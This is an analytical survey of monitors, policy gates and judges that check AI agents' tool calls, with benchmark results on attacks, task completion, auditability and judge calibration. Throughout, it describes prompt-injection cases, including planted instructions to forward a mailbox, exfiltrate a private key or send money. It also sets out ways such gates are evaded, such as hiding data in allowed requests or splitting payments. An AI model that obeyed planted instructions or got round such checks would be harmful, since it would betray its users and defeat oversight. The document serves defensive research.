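David et al. and Shivakumar et al. both checked their main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The remaining doubt is how well the mathematics matches the running system.

David and colleagues assume nothing about the agent, but they do assume that every relevant effect reaches the monitor before it happens and that the monitor receives a correct description of it. A monitor inside the operating system, for example, receives only encrypted web traffic and cannot distinguish a request that reads a page from one that submits a form, so the check has to come before encryption. Their formal model records a web request's destination and type but not its text, so it misses anything the agent hides in the text of an allowed request. They verified the theorem in Lean, but not the hooks that intercept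 requests, and the paper reports no measurements of a working system.

Agenra comes closer to the running system, because the verified code itself checks each live call. When a person approves an email, Agenra issues a permit for that exact email and marks it as used before the mail tool runs. The permit therefore does not cover an edited version or a second send. Lean can prove that these rules hold, but not that the person was right to approve the email. If a tired reviewer approves the message about the tenant in hospital, the permit is valid and the email goes out.

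Shivakumar and colleagues list other things they take on trust, including the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the verified core, the tools' descriptions of themselves, and the filters that remove private fields from a document. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time, and they don't show that a policy contains every rule it needs. An early version of the paper's policy for sending a report allowed only public text to go to a colleague called Alice, so an unrelated public document could be sent to her in place of the report. The researchers added a rule about which tool must have produced the text, but someone had to notice the gap first.

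### Judging less by tracking where data came from

A mistaken or corrupted judge can do less harm when fewer decisions depend on meaning. A judge has to interpret a sentence to decide whether it reveals something about a person's health, but code can check whether the sentence came from a tenant's message, provided its source was recorded.

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PCAS that keeps such records. It stores every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever it influenced. An item depends on any other item that leads to it through one or more arrows. In the plumber's case, the chain might run from the tenant's message to the assistant's summary and then to the email. A rule could then refuse any email that depends on a tenant's message and is addressed to someone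 unlisted. Code can apply that rule without reading the email's text, so the decision doesn't require the judge.

The same records can support rules about approvals. In one of PCAS's test cases, a team of agents assesses drug side effects, and an agent must get a supervisor's approval before it queries a database of drug labels. The graph shows whether the approval came first and whether it belongs to the agent making the query, so an old approval from another session doesn't count.

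CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, reduces the judge's work in another way. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes it as generating a program from the user's request before the task begins, then running that program under rules about where data may flow. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell the plumber when to come. The program would look up the plumber's address, extract a time from the tenant's message and send it. If that message contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the program has no step for doing so, and no judge has to recognise the trick. But the program can't respond to anything unforeseen, such as a message saying that the plumber has changed.

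Tracking is also crude, because a language model's output can draw on anything it has read. PCAS usually links an action to the latest message in the agent's conversation, and through that message to everything before it. After the assistant has read one tenant's message, PCAS treats every later email in that conversation as dependent on it, even an unrelated one about a dripping tap.

A later version of Palumbo and colleagues' paper, which calls the system FORGE, measures how this affects an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and banking tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. Every agent had a simple built-in defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of results. With no further policy, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. One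 policy refused any consequential action once untrusted text had entered the agent's context, and the agent completed 33.2% of tasks. A finer policy traced the individual details of each action, such as the recipient, and the agent completed 62.5%. Each policy cut the share of successful attacks to below 1%.

### Two tests of rules held in code

PCAS is better known for another result, a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%. Three models attempted six customer-service tasks that tend to provoke violations, such as requests to cancel a booking that the company's policy protects from cancellation. Each model attempted each task five times with the monitor and five times without it, for 90 runs in each condition. The percentages are the shares of runs that both obeyed the policy and got the task right. No monitored run broke the policy, and the six that failed did so because of errors in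 the model's reasoning.

The veto accounts for only part of the gain, because when PCAS refuses an action, it also returns the condition that failed and may suggest what to do next. On a task about returning goods, Google's Gemini failed all five runs without the monitor because it tried to change the order before looking it up. With the monitor, it passed all five. The size of the gain also depends on the choice of tasks, since a monitor has less to correct where agents seldom break the rules. In the later version of the paper, which covers hundreds of task-model pairings, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

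*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test of the Open Agent Passport against human attackers. The passport is a signed file that lists which tools an agent may use and within what limits, and code checks it before every tool call. Uchibeke's company, APort, invited the public to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers and offered a $5,000 prize at the hardest level.

At the easiest level, the policy allowed transfers to almost anyone and set high limits. Players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and the code refused only five of the 586 that reached the policy check. This level therefore measures how often people can persuade the model when the code hardly intervenes. At the hardest level, none of the players' 879 attempts succeeded.

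Zero successes in 879 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of roughly one in 300. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the probability of 879 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^879, which is still 5% when p is about 0.34%. Attempts by the same player are probably not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

A bigger problem is that the two levels differ in how much they allow. In one place, Uchibeke says the hardest level's policy grants no capabilities and sets a $0 limit. In another, he says it permits transfers to approved recipients within limits. Under a $0 limit, the gate would block honest transfers too, and a bank could get the same security by switching the agent off. The comparison shows that the code still blocked transfers after players had persuaded the model to make them, but not how much useful work such a strict policy would permit. Players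 also chose which level to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the system.

If the floor argument's premises hold and the policy forbids a transfer, a success rate of zero follows logically, and no experiment is needed to establish it. An experiment can test the premises, for instance by inviting people to find a route around the check or to tamper with the passport. Uchibeke acknowledges that the players favoured persuasion over technical attacks, so the bounty did little to test the part of the argument most likely to fail. The paper's version of the passport also assesses each call separately, so an attacker could split a large payment into many small ones. A running total, like the assistant's daily cap, would catch this.

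### Holding an action instead of refusing it

The usual complaint about strict rules is that they stop useful work, and the AgentDojo results support it. This happens partly because a gate has to allow or block an action when the agent proposes it, and at that point an ordinary step and the start of an attack can look identical.

Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, postpones the decision until just before the action becomes irreversible. In their example, a coding agent follows an online guide that tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides say the same. Kairos writes the script to a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. A fixed rule refuses that request. Kairos now has evidence about the script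 and discards it before it reaches the real project.

How Kairos handles an action depends on its type. It can apply a file change to a copy. It can hold an outgoing message while the agent continues with a stand-in reply, provided the agent doesn't need the real one. A request for a web page has to wait for a decision, because the agent needs the content to continue. Unlike Ray's gate, Kairos could also enforce the rule about confirmed payments by holding a payment until the confirmation arrives.

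In Kairos, fixed rules refuse some actions outright. The policy releases others when the values that steer them, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to that destination. Everything else goes to a language model or a person. The model can therefore approve only actions the policy has left undecided, and it cannot overturn a refusal. If the model's answer is missing or unreadable, Kairos refuses the action.

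Hempel and colleagues tested this on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 629 attacks, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the deciding model. They compared it with CaMeL and with Progent, in which a language model writes a policy for each task and code enforces it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
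| Kairos, refusing everything the policy leaves undecided | No measurable difference from full Kairos | 42.7% |
| Kairos in full | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Holding actions and consulting a model roughly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with the strict version, with no measurable loss of security. That answers the complaint well, at least on this benchmark, but the result calls for caution. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they tested Kairos on simulated tools rather than at the system boundary for which they designed it. No person was available to approve blocked actions, which may have hurt CaMeL most. They also left out all outright refusal rules so that their knowledge of the attacks would not make the result look better. The 2.7% is therefore the result for a policy and a model working together without any hard veto. Such rules would block the actions they forbid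 however badly the model judged.

Holding an action works less well when later steps depend on it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks kept 90% of their success rate when they had to continue past one held action, and 62% when they had to continue past two or more. Attackers can also target the deciding model. When an automated attacker rewrote its planted instructions over six rounds to get past Kairos, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The model took the attacker's additions to that document as part of what the user wanted.

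## What does a code-held veto add to auditability, and what does it cost in judgment?

In March 2026, Microsoft gave auditing as one of its reasons for keeping language models out of its toolkit's allow-or-deny step. The developers wanted a gate that they could test and others could check afterwards, so its decisions could not depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". Written rules also take under a millisecond to evaluate, whereas checks that use a language model add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A gate that calls no outside model also keeps working when a model service fails.

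In exchange, as the developers acknowledge, people have to do any reasoning about open text when they write the rules or when they review trial runs in which the gate only reports what it would have done. So for Ray's assistant, nothing reads the email to the plumber before the gate decides.

By June, the toolkit allowed models again. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets classifiers and language-model judges attach their findings to a proposed action as "annotations". A policy engine then applies written rules to the annotations and returns the verdict. In one evaluation, Microsoft used a written rule to require authorization before an agent touched sensitive records, and a classifier for a second requirement that depended on meaning.

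Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* still lists the March decision as accepted, and strictly speaking the two are compatible, because code gives the verdict in either case. But only some of the reasons given in March still apply. The same annotations still produce the same verdict, and developers can test the rules on invented annotations. However, the gate is slower and again depends on a model being available. Microsoft puts the median response time of its own decision model at about 85 milliseconds, which is within the range that counted against language models in March.

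### A decision that an auditor can repeat

An auditor checking a decision months later needs everything that went into it. For the plumber's email, that might be the following record (the version numbers are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Send email to the plumber's address, with the full text |
| Facts from code | Time; access not revoked; address absent from version 12 of the approved list |
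| Rule | Personal data, version 7: block if the text gives health details about an identifiable person, or gives account details |
| Other matching rules | Ask before messages to tradespeople; allow messages about repairs |
| Order of precedence | Block, then ask, then allow |
| Judge | Name and exact version |
| Questions | All three, word for word, with any shared instructions |
| Scores | Health 0.93; identity 0.81; account details 0.02 |
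| Thresholds | 0.5 for each question |
| Outcome | Block |

With this record, the auditor can repeat the decision without consulting the judge. The personal-data rule calls for a block if

unlisted ∧ [(s₁ ≥ 0.5 ∧ s₂ ≥ 0.5) ∨ s₃ ≥ 0.5]

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores for health, identity and account details, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Anyone who puts the logged values into this formula and applies the order of precedence will get the outcome the gate got, however many years later.

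Asking the judge again, however, could change the decision. If it now scored the identity question at 0.47, the personal-data rule would no longer apply, and the gate would ask the user instead of blocking. Hosted judges change over time, and vendors also withdraw them. One of the models Beno tested went out of service before the last experiments. Beno checked the version identifier returned with the responses, but warns that a matching identifier doesn't rule out changes in how the vendor runs the model. A builder who stores a copy of an open-weight judge can consult it again, though small numerical differences between machines may still push a score near the threshold across it.

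A new score of 0.47 wouldn't show that the gate had acted wrongly, since the gate acted on an earlier score of 0.81. But the log is the only evidence of that earlier score, so the code has to store the score when it makes the decision.

The log also needs the full text of the request, because the layout alone may change the scores. Beno took shared instructions that were repeated in every question and put them in a single place in the request. The share of violations that the model Classify-1 caught then fell by 11.1 percentage points, though some of that drop may be variation between runs on different dates.

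Logged scores also let the auditor test other rules. With a threshold of 0.85, the identity score of 0.81 would have fallen short, and the gate would have asked the user. The auditor can apply that threshold to a year of emails and count the decisions that change. The count is exact when each email is considered on its own, but it doesn't predict how the year would have gone, because a different answer may change what the agent does next.

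Microsoft's own template for such records leaves out much of this. The company's *Tutorial 50* shows how to answer an auditor who asks why the gate allowed an action. The toolkit rates each record's completeness by five fields: which agent acted, how far the system trusted it at the time, which rules the gate evaluated, what type of action it was, and the outcome. In the tutorial's example, the record of a payment agent's transfer is rated 60% complete from the audit log alone and 100% once the trust score and rule results are added. A record can therefore be rated 100% complete without the judge's version, the questions, the scores or the thresholds, and nobody could replay the plumber decision from such a record.

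The toolkit also assembles these records only on request, by querying logs that other components keep. According to Microsoft's *ADR-0018*, this adds no work while the gate is deciding, and the toolkit reports any gaps. The approach works for facts that are already logged, but it can't recover a score that nobody stored.

Logging the email in full has a drawback, because the audit log then contains the fact about the tenant that the gate kept from the plumber. A builder can instead log a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that lets an auditor confirm that a surviving copy is genuine. But if no copy survives, nobody can check whether the judge read the email correctly.

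### Three questions an auditor may ask

An auditor can replay a logged decision to check whether the gate applied its rule, but the replay doesn't show whether the score was right or whether the rule is a good one.

A test in Eisele (2026), in *LangChain4j Decision Models*, a programming tutorial, shows how little that can settle. A user asked for a refund of exactly 19 cents, and the proposed action was a refund of 1,900 cents. A small decision model scored the match between the two at 0.936. Eisele had set the threshold for approval at 0.90, so the code accepted a refund of €19 in place of €0.19. An auditor who replays this will find each time that 0.936 exceeds 0.90 and that the code did its job. The mistake only comes to light when someone reads the request beside the action. (A plain comparison of the two amounts would have caught it, but the code would have needed the requested amount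 as a number and not as part of a sentence.)

To learn how often the judge is wrong, the auditor needs a sample of actions that people have labelled without seeing the scores. The sample has to include actions the gate allowed, because an auditor who reads only the blocked emails will find false blocks but no misses.

The rule's owner has to judge whether it is a good rule. The landlord might object that a plumber who lets himself in should know that nobody is home. The tenant might object that even people on the approved list shouldn't know about the hospital. The log can provide evidence, such as a list of every email the rule stopped last month, but it can't settle the disagreement.

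Separate scores alone let an auditor see which of the judge's answers to dispute. If code applies the rule to those scores, the auditor can also rule out a misapplied policy and directly examine how the judge interpreted the email.

### Risk scores without a model

One way to make the score itself repeatable is to compute it without a model. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, a draft standard, describes a gate that adds up points:

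RS = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom)

RS is the risk score, B depends on the type of action, and the other terms add points for the resource, the circumstances, the agent's recent history and unusual patterns of requests. A payment starts at 35 points and a read at 0. A sensitive resource adds 15 points, a restricted one adds 45, and a request outside working hours adds 15. At the standard setting, the gate approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score 70 or more. The same request with the same history always gets the same score, so an auditor can recompute both the score and the decision.

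The total can still be a poor guide to risk. In Fernandez's demonstration, an agent read weather reports that contained planted instructions to send $9,999 to an attacker. It tried twice, and the gate denied both transfers with a score of 80 (35 for a payment plus 45 for a restricted resource). The agent then tried to move $50 to savings, a legitimate transfer that also scored 80, and this third denial locked it out for five minutes. Fernandez points out that the demonstration put every account in the strictest class, and that a transfer to savings would normally score 50 and go to a person. Even then, the amount and the recipient would not affect the score. Somebody also still has to judge which accounts are dangerous, in advance, when assigning the classes.

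A gate can sign and store a learned score as easily as a computed one, so Fernandez's claim that a machine-learning model cannot supply the fixed, signed record that institutions need for accountability seems too strong. But a learned score usually lacks a derivation that an outsider can repeat and dispute. An outsider can check that 35 and 45 make 80 and ask whoever chose the 35 to defend it, but nobody chose the 0.81 that the judge gave for identity.

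A points formula can provide accountability in the sense of establishing what happened and who set the terms, as long as the institution records who chose the points. If accountability also means justifying the result, someone has to defend the weights with evidence, such as a test on labelled actions. People picked the weights by hand, and the arithmetic doesn't show why a payment should start at 35 points rather than 25.

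Repeatability helps people find faults. In an earlier version of the formula, eleven harmless reads of public data raised an unrelated transfer's score from 50 points to 70, so the gate denied the transfer when it should have gone to a person. Because the gate was deterministic, Fernandez could reproduce the error, trace it to a counter that mixed different kinds of request, and confirm that a new version fixed the error.

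A log can mislead an auditor even when every decision in it is correct. Fernandez ran 20 requests through the gate, which denied or escalated 14. When a filter in front of the gate reduced each request to a harmless-looking read, the gate approved all 20. Each approval would pass a replay, and a reviewer might take the absence of denials as a sign of good behaviour. Fernandez suggests tracking the share of requests that the gate stops or escalates, and regularly submitting dangerous test requests to confirm that it still denies them.

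To make tampering visible, the protocol chains its log entries together:

hₙ = SHA-256(eₙ ∥ hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the chain so far, ∥ joins the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every later one. An operator who holds the signing key could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onward, so someone outside has to keep a recent hash for comparison. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the gate wrote it.

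### What happened when code overrode a model

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, tested record-keeping and control by code separately, so the contribution of each can be seen. Their system packages a policy as a versioned "skill" that specifies which documents to search, what evidence an answer needs, when a person must review it and what to log. A language model proposes an answer. An audit step can then check the citations and complete the record without changing the answer, and a deterministic controller can replace the answer under fixed rules.

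The researchers compared 13 methods on 600 tasks. Every method that used a model used the same small one, Gemma4. The tasks were split equally among four types: answering questions about a policy, checking compliance, classifying risks and detecting conflicts between policies. The correct decision was always "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". The best conventional method, which gave the model relevant documents to read, got 49.8% right. The skill with the audit step got 53.8%, and adding the controller raised that to 61.2%.

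That overall gain of 44 tasks came with many new errors. The controller changed the model's decision on 401 tasks. It corrected 181 wrong answers, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 83.

| Task type | Correct without the controller | Correct with it | Change in correct answers, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% | −13 |
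| Compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% | +3 |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% | −35 |
| Conflict detection | 40.7% | 100.0% | +89 |

The controller's overall gain came entirely from conflict detection. On the other 450 tasks, it lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Conflict detection was unusually easy for code because the correct answer to all 150 tasks was "needs review", so a program that always returned that answer would also have scored 100%. The changes on policy questions and compliance could be chance, but the 23.3-point fall on risk classification is too large to be.

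The controller had almost no effect on the audit trail. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues measured audit completeness, the extent to which a method's output contains the fields needed to reconstruct a decision. With the audit step, completeness was 1.000 whether or not the controller was used. Without the audit step, adding the controller raised completeness only from 0.874 to 0.875. The improvement came from record-keeping, so a builder can keep complete records without letting code overrule the model.

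A full record of a model's verdict shows an auditor what the model received and answered, but to repeat the step from one to the other, the auditor has to run the model again. When code decides from logged scores, the auditor can replay the decision exactly, which a good record alone does not allow.

The study has several weaknesses. Its eleven policies are short texts, many of them invented, and a single expert supplied the correct answers. The researchers had also analysed errors on these same 600 tasks while developing the controller, which probably improved its results and makes its losses on risk classification more striking. With a larger model, the controller might have had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. The controller replaced answers, whereas a veto can only stop actions, so the results don't apply directly to a gate like the assistant's.

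Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend using a controller only where code can express the policy precisely, such as an explicit prohibition or a missing document. By that test, the daily cap belongs in code. Replacing a reading of the plumber's email with a fixed rule would probably work poorly, as it did for risk classification.

### Proving that the check ran

An auditor inside the company can inspect the gate, but a customer who deals with someone else's agent over the internet must rely on the operator's claim that there is one. Attestation gives the customer cryptographic proof instead. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built an attestation system for agents whose inner workings the operator wants to keep private.

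The operator runs the safety check and the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a computer. When the check loads, the environment computes a hash of the check's code. The private agent loads afterwards and runs under the check's control. For each response, the environment signs a statement containing the code hash and a second hash of the user's message and the response. The user computes the same hashes from the published code and the conversation, compares them with the statement, and verifies the signature with the cloud provider's key.

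In simulated attacks, verification detected all 10 attempts to change the check's code and all 200 attempts to alter the statement or the response. The protected system was 25% to 38% slower than an ordinary one, and its server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

A valid proof shows that the published check ran, but not that its result was correct. In the same experiments, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and only 59% of its alarms were correct. Publishing the check also lets a dishonest operator study it and build an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety.

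The judge in these experiments was a classifier hosted on an outside service, so the signed statement covered the code that queried the model but not the model itself. For the email assistant, attestation could prove to the tenant that the gate queried a judge about the message and applied a threshold of 0.5 to the result, but not that the vendor ran the version of the judge named in the log or that the assistant had no other way to send mail.

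## How accurate are the scores when nobody interferes with them?

To find out whether 0.81 was a sensible score for identity in the plumber decision, somebody has to run the judge on labelled actions and count its mistakes. Replaying the decision can't show this. Beno ran such a test on a policy engine in which code uses a decision model's scores to decide. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes this kind of gate and used the results to choose its models, so the test isn't disinterested. But the dataset, rule texts and test code are public, so others can repeat it.

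### A test on 2,643 tool calls

Real users' tool calls are private, so Beno built synthetic ones. They include shell commands, file edits and calls to outside services across 106 scenarios, such as cleaning up a code repository or messaging a colleague. Many harmless calls resemble hazardous ones, for example a dry run of a deletion or a note that quotes a deletion command.

GPT-6 wrote the calls and labelled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled them without seeing GPT-6's answers, and the two agreed on 99.9% of the labels. Models also settled the disagreements, following a written rulebook. Beno held out 44 whole scenarios, containing 1,108 calls, which no model scored while the test was being prepared. The main results cover 22 decision models and two general language models on 23 rules that require blocking a call or asking the user. The threshold was 0.5.

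When each rule was a single sentence, TypeSafe's Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the violations but also interrupted 77 of 252 entirely harmless actions (30.6%). Beno then added examples and counterexamples to every rule. For example, removing generated files counts as permanent deletion even if a comment calls it safe, but moving a file to the trash does not. With these additions, Jev caught 98.2% of violations and interrupted 12 harmless actions (4.8%).

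| Judge | Violations caught, one-sentence rules | Harmless actions interrupted | Violations caught, with examples | Harmless actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% | 30.6% | 98.2% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% | 11.5% | 98.6% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 87.0% | 21.8% | 98.5% | 11.5% |
| Liquid d1 | 83.9% | 28.6% | 96.8% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (general model) | 69.5% | 11.9% | 92.5% | 16.3% |
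| Clef Flash | 54.0% | 12.3% | 80.1% | 11.1% |
| Classify-1 | 61.8% | 43.3% | 69.9% | 29.0% |

With the examples, all 23 models that were still available caught a larger share of violations, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. The examples seem to work by showing where a rule's boundary lies, not by giving the model words to match. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions, the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, although six weaker ones lost 2 to 10 points.

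Some of the improvement may come from showing the judge where the labels draw the line, rather than from better judgment. The labels follow a rulebook that draws the same boundaries as the examples, so a judge given only one sentence may have "missed" a violation because it read the rule in a narrower but defensible way. The advice for builders is the same either way, because a judge can't apply a boundary that nobody wrote down.

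The labels are a bigger worry. No person reviewed the holdout labels before the tests, though one reviewer later checked one model's misses. If GPT-6 and Claude share a blind spot, a judge with the same blind spot will have its errors scored as correct. Beno also reused the holdout after seeing results. On 16 scenarios written later, the examples still helped, but Jev did a little worse than before, catching 95.6% of violations and interrupting 4 of 60 harmless actions.

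### Why a low error rate still interrupts so much

With one-sentence rules, Jev wrongly reported a violation on only 2.49% of the occasions when an action did not break the rule in question. But the gate puts 23 rules to every action, and one false match is enough to interrupt it. If the errors were independent, the share of harmless actions interrupted would be

1 − (1 − 0.0249)²³ ≈ 0.44

or about 44%. The observed 30.6% suggests that errors cluster, so that an action which confuses the judge on one rule tends to confuse it on others. At a rate of 2.49%, the 252 harmless actions would have attracted about 144 false matches. Those fell on 77 actions, which would be nearly two each.

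The true rate may be lower on harmless actions, so clustering may not be the whole explanation. The 2.49% comes from all the actions in the holdout, and only about a quarter of the answers behind it concern the 252 harmless ones. Most of the others concern actions that broke a different rule, and false matches on a neighbouring rule are probably more likely for those.

The error rate per rule poorly predicts how often a gate will interrupt people. When examples were included, Liquid d1-ultra had a false-positive rate of 0.23%, about a quarter of Jev's 0.83%, but it interrupted a slightly larger share of harmless actions (6.0% against 4.8%). Beno recommends counting interruptions per action.

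The hazardous actions in the holdout broke about two rules each, so a judge that missed one violation often caught another. With one-sentence rules, Jev missed 10.7% of violations, but it missed every violation in only 3.1% of hazardous actions. With examples, that figure was 1.3%, or about 10 of 768 actions. Catching only some of an action's violations can still lead to too weak a response. If the judge misses a violation that requires blocking the action and catches one that only requires asking the user, the user gets a question where the policy called for a refusal.

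### Evidence that never reaches the judge

Some errors have little to do with the judge's ability. Beno took 20 actions longer than 16 KiB (roughly 16,000 characters) and cut each one off at that length. For 19 of 21 models, the share of violations caught fell by 9 to 39 percentage points. With the fuller rules, ten models all dropped from 100% to 65.2%, presumably because the hazard was in the text that had been cut. Twenty actions is a small sample, but switching among those ten models would not have helped. A builder can use a model that accepts longer inputs, as Agent Approve does for oversized actions, or have the code send any action it cuts to a person for review.

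A judge can give a high score even when it lacks information it needs. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13 and five open decision models on generated questions whose answers follow from a stated rule. One rule set a support ticket's priority from the urgency of the problem, the customer's anger and the customer's tier. When the researchers deleted the line giving the tier, two priority levels fitted equally well, so the judge should have split its probability between them. Jev still gave the level it rated most likely an average probability of 0.89. The code therefore has to check itself that the facts a rule depends on are present.

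A judge can also receive the decisive fact and ignore it. Whether a transfer is authorised depends on who asked for it, and Ray tested whether judges take that into account. Ray took the final tool call from each of 123 task plans in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks, and had a judge score it twice. The action and instruction stayed the same, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from material returned by a tool in the other. Ray measured how often the unauthorised version got the higher score, counting ties as half, so a judge that ignores the source gets 0.5.

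A model with half a billion parameters scored 0.500, one with 3 billion scored 0.561 and one with 7 billion scored 0.967. Three models are too few to show that size made the difference. Even the 0.967 reflects only whether the model put the two calls in each pair in the right order. A correctly ordered pair with scores of 0.30 and 0.31 counts as a success, but a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would let both calls through.

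### How well do the scores separate violations from harmless actions?

Ray also compared 23 judges, including open models, closed models and models trained as guards, on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals an attacker might plant. Ray measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, so even the best one put about one pair in seven in the wrong order. Larger models were not reliably better. The judges saw the instructions without the context of a full tool call, which probably made the task harder than it would be in a well-built gate.

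A builder can't tell from a judge's AUC how many violations a gate will miss. For example, two judges could both have an AUC of 0.9. Judge X scores 90% of violations above every harmless email and the other 10% below every harmless email. Judge Y scores every violation above 90% of the harmless emails but below the remaining 10%. A builder using Judge Y can catch every violation by setting a threshold that also stops 10% of harmless email. A builder using Judge X who can't accept a miss rate above 5% has to stop all harmless email. Ray therefore asks evaluators to report the miss rate and the false-block rate at the threshold they intend to use.

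For a fixed task, a classifier trained on that task may be a better choice than a general-purpose judge. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared decision models with conventional classifiers trained on labelled examples of each task. On simulated workflow decisions, a classifier with under half a billion parameters was right 79.3% of the time and Jev 73.2%. On sorting requests to a virtual assistant into 150 types, the figures were 95.3% and 91.3%. Where no model did well, as in predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack, training on labelled examples made no reliable difference.

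This advantage depends on having labelled examples. Beno's engine has to accept any new rule a user writes, and nobody has labelled examples for those. But the assistant's personal-data rule is common and rarely changes, so a trained classifier would be worth trying there.

Overall accuracy may also hide the errors that matter most. According to Beno, Yixuan Liu's *Evaluating System One Models for Agent Security Decisions* (2026), which covered prompt injection detection and harmful request screening, found that a good overall score can hide categories of attack that the models miss with high confidence. If 5 of every 100 violations belong to one such category, a judge can catch 95% of violations and none of those five. A gate that refers uncertain cases to a person won't refer these, because the judge reports high confidence.

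### What a score of 0.9 is worth

Vendors offer decision models on the promise that their probabilities mean what they say. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the emails it scores at 0.9 really do break the rule. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps:

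ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. Zero is perfect, apart from some sampling noise.

Rafe and Das measured errors of 0.033 for Jev on the workflow decisions and 0.032 on the assistant requests, which is close to what the vendor promises. On four social-science tasks, the error was 0.251. The same model's accuracy can therefore vary widely between tasks, and users can't detect this from the scores alone. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) likewise concludes that training a model to be calibrated can't guarantee calibration on new kinds of data, so builders have to check it on their own task.

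Calibration also varies a good deal between models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which tested decision models inside agents, reports a calibration error of 6.8% for Jev and 2.6% for a model called Cygnet. Cloudflare's Clef was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.76. Google's Gemma, a general model whose probabilities the researchers read from its likelihood for each answer, was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.79.

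*From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared Jev on prompt-injection detection with Prompt Guard 2, a classifier built for that purpose. After the researchers recalibrated Prompt Guard 2 on examples of the target task, Jev's probabilities were not consistently better than the classifier's.

Good calibration isn't enough for a gate, either. If 2% of emails break the rule, a judge that scores every email at 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Rafe and Das's results show a milder version of this problem. Jev was equally well calibrated on workflow decisions and assistant requests. But suppose code accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, chosen on separate data to keep errors near 5%, and sends the rest elsewhere. It could accept 93% of the assistant requests but only 17% of the workflow decisions.

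Being too cautious sounds harmless, but it can wreck a gate that takes the probabilities literally. Sharma and colleagues supposed that missing a phishing email costs as much as 20 false alarms. If p is the probability that an email is phishing, flagging it is worthwhile when

20p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/21 ≈ 0.048

The arithmetic is right if the probabilities are accurate. But Jev was underconfident and gave nearly all the legitimate emails more than a 4.8% chance of being illegitimate, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, although about half were legitimate. On ticket priority, setting a priority too low cost twice as much per level as setting it too high. Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost roughly doubled Jev's total cost compared with taking its top answer. The same method reduced the total cost for two weaker models because their top answers were so often wrong.

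### The same facts in other words

Sharma and colleagues also reworded the ticket-priority rule in several ways without changing its meaning. Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across these wordings, more than that of any other decision model they tested. On the phishing emails, asking Jev "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" instead of asking directly about phishing lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

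Splitting a judgment into narrow questions doesn't prevent these problems, and it can produce contradictions. Adding as many as 20 other questions to a request barely changed any model's answers, so the questions seem to be independent, as TypeSafe intends. But in a test on company policies, Jev gave a severity of zero to a third of the requests it correctly flagged as non-compliant. A gate that blocked only requests rated both non-compliant and severe would have let those through.

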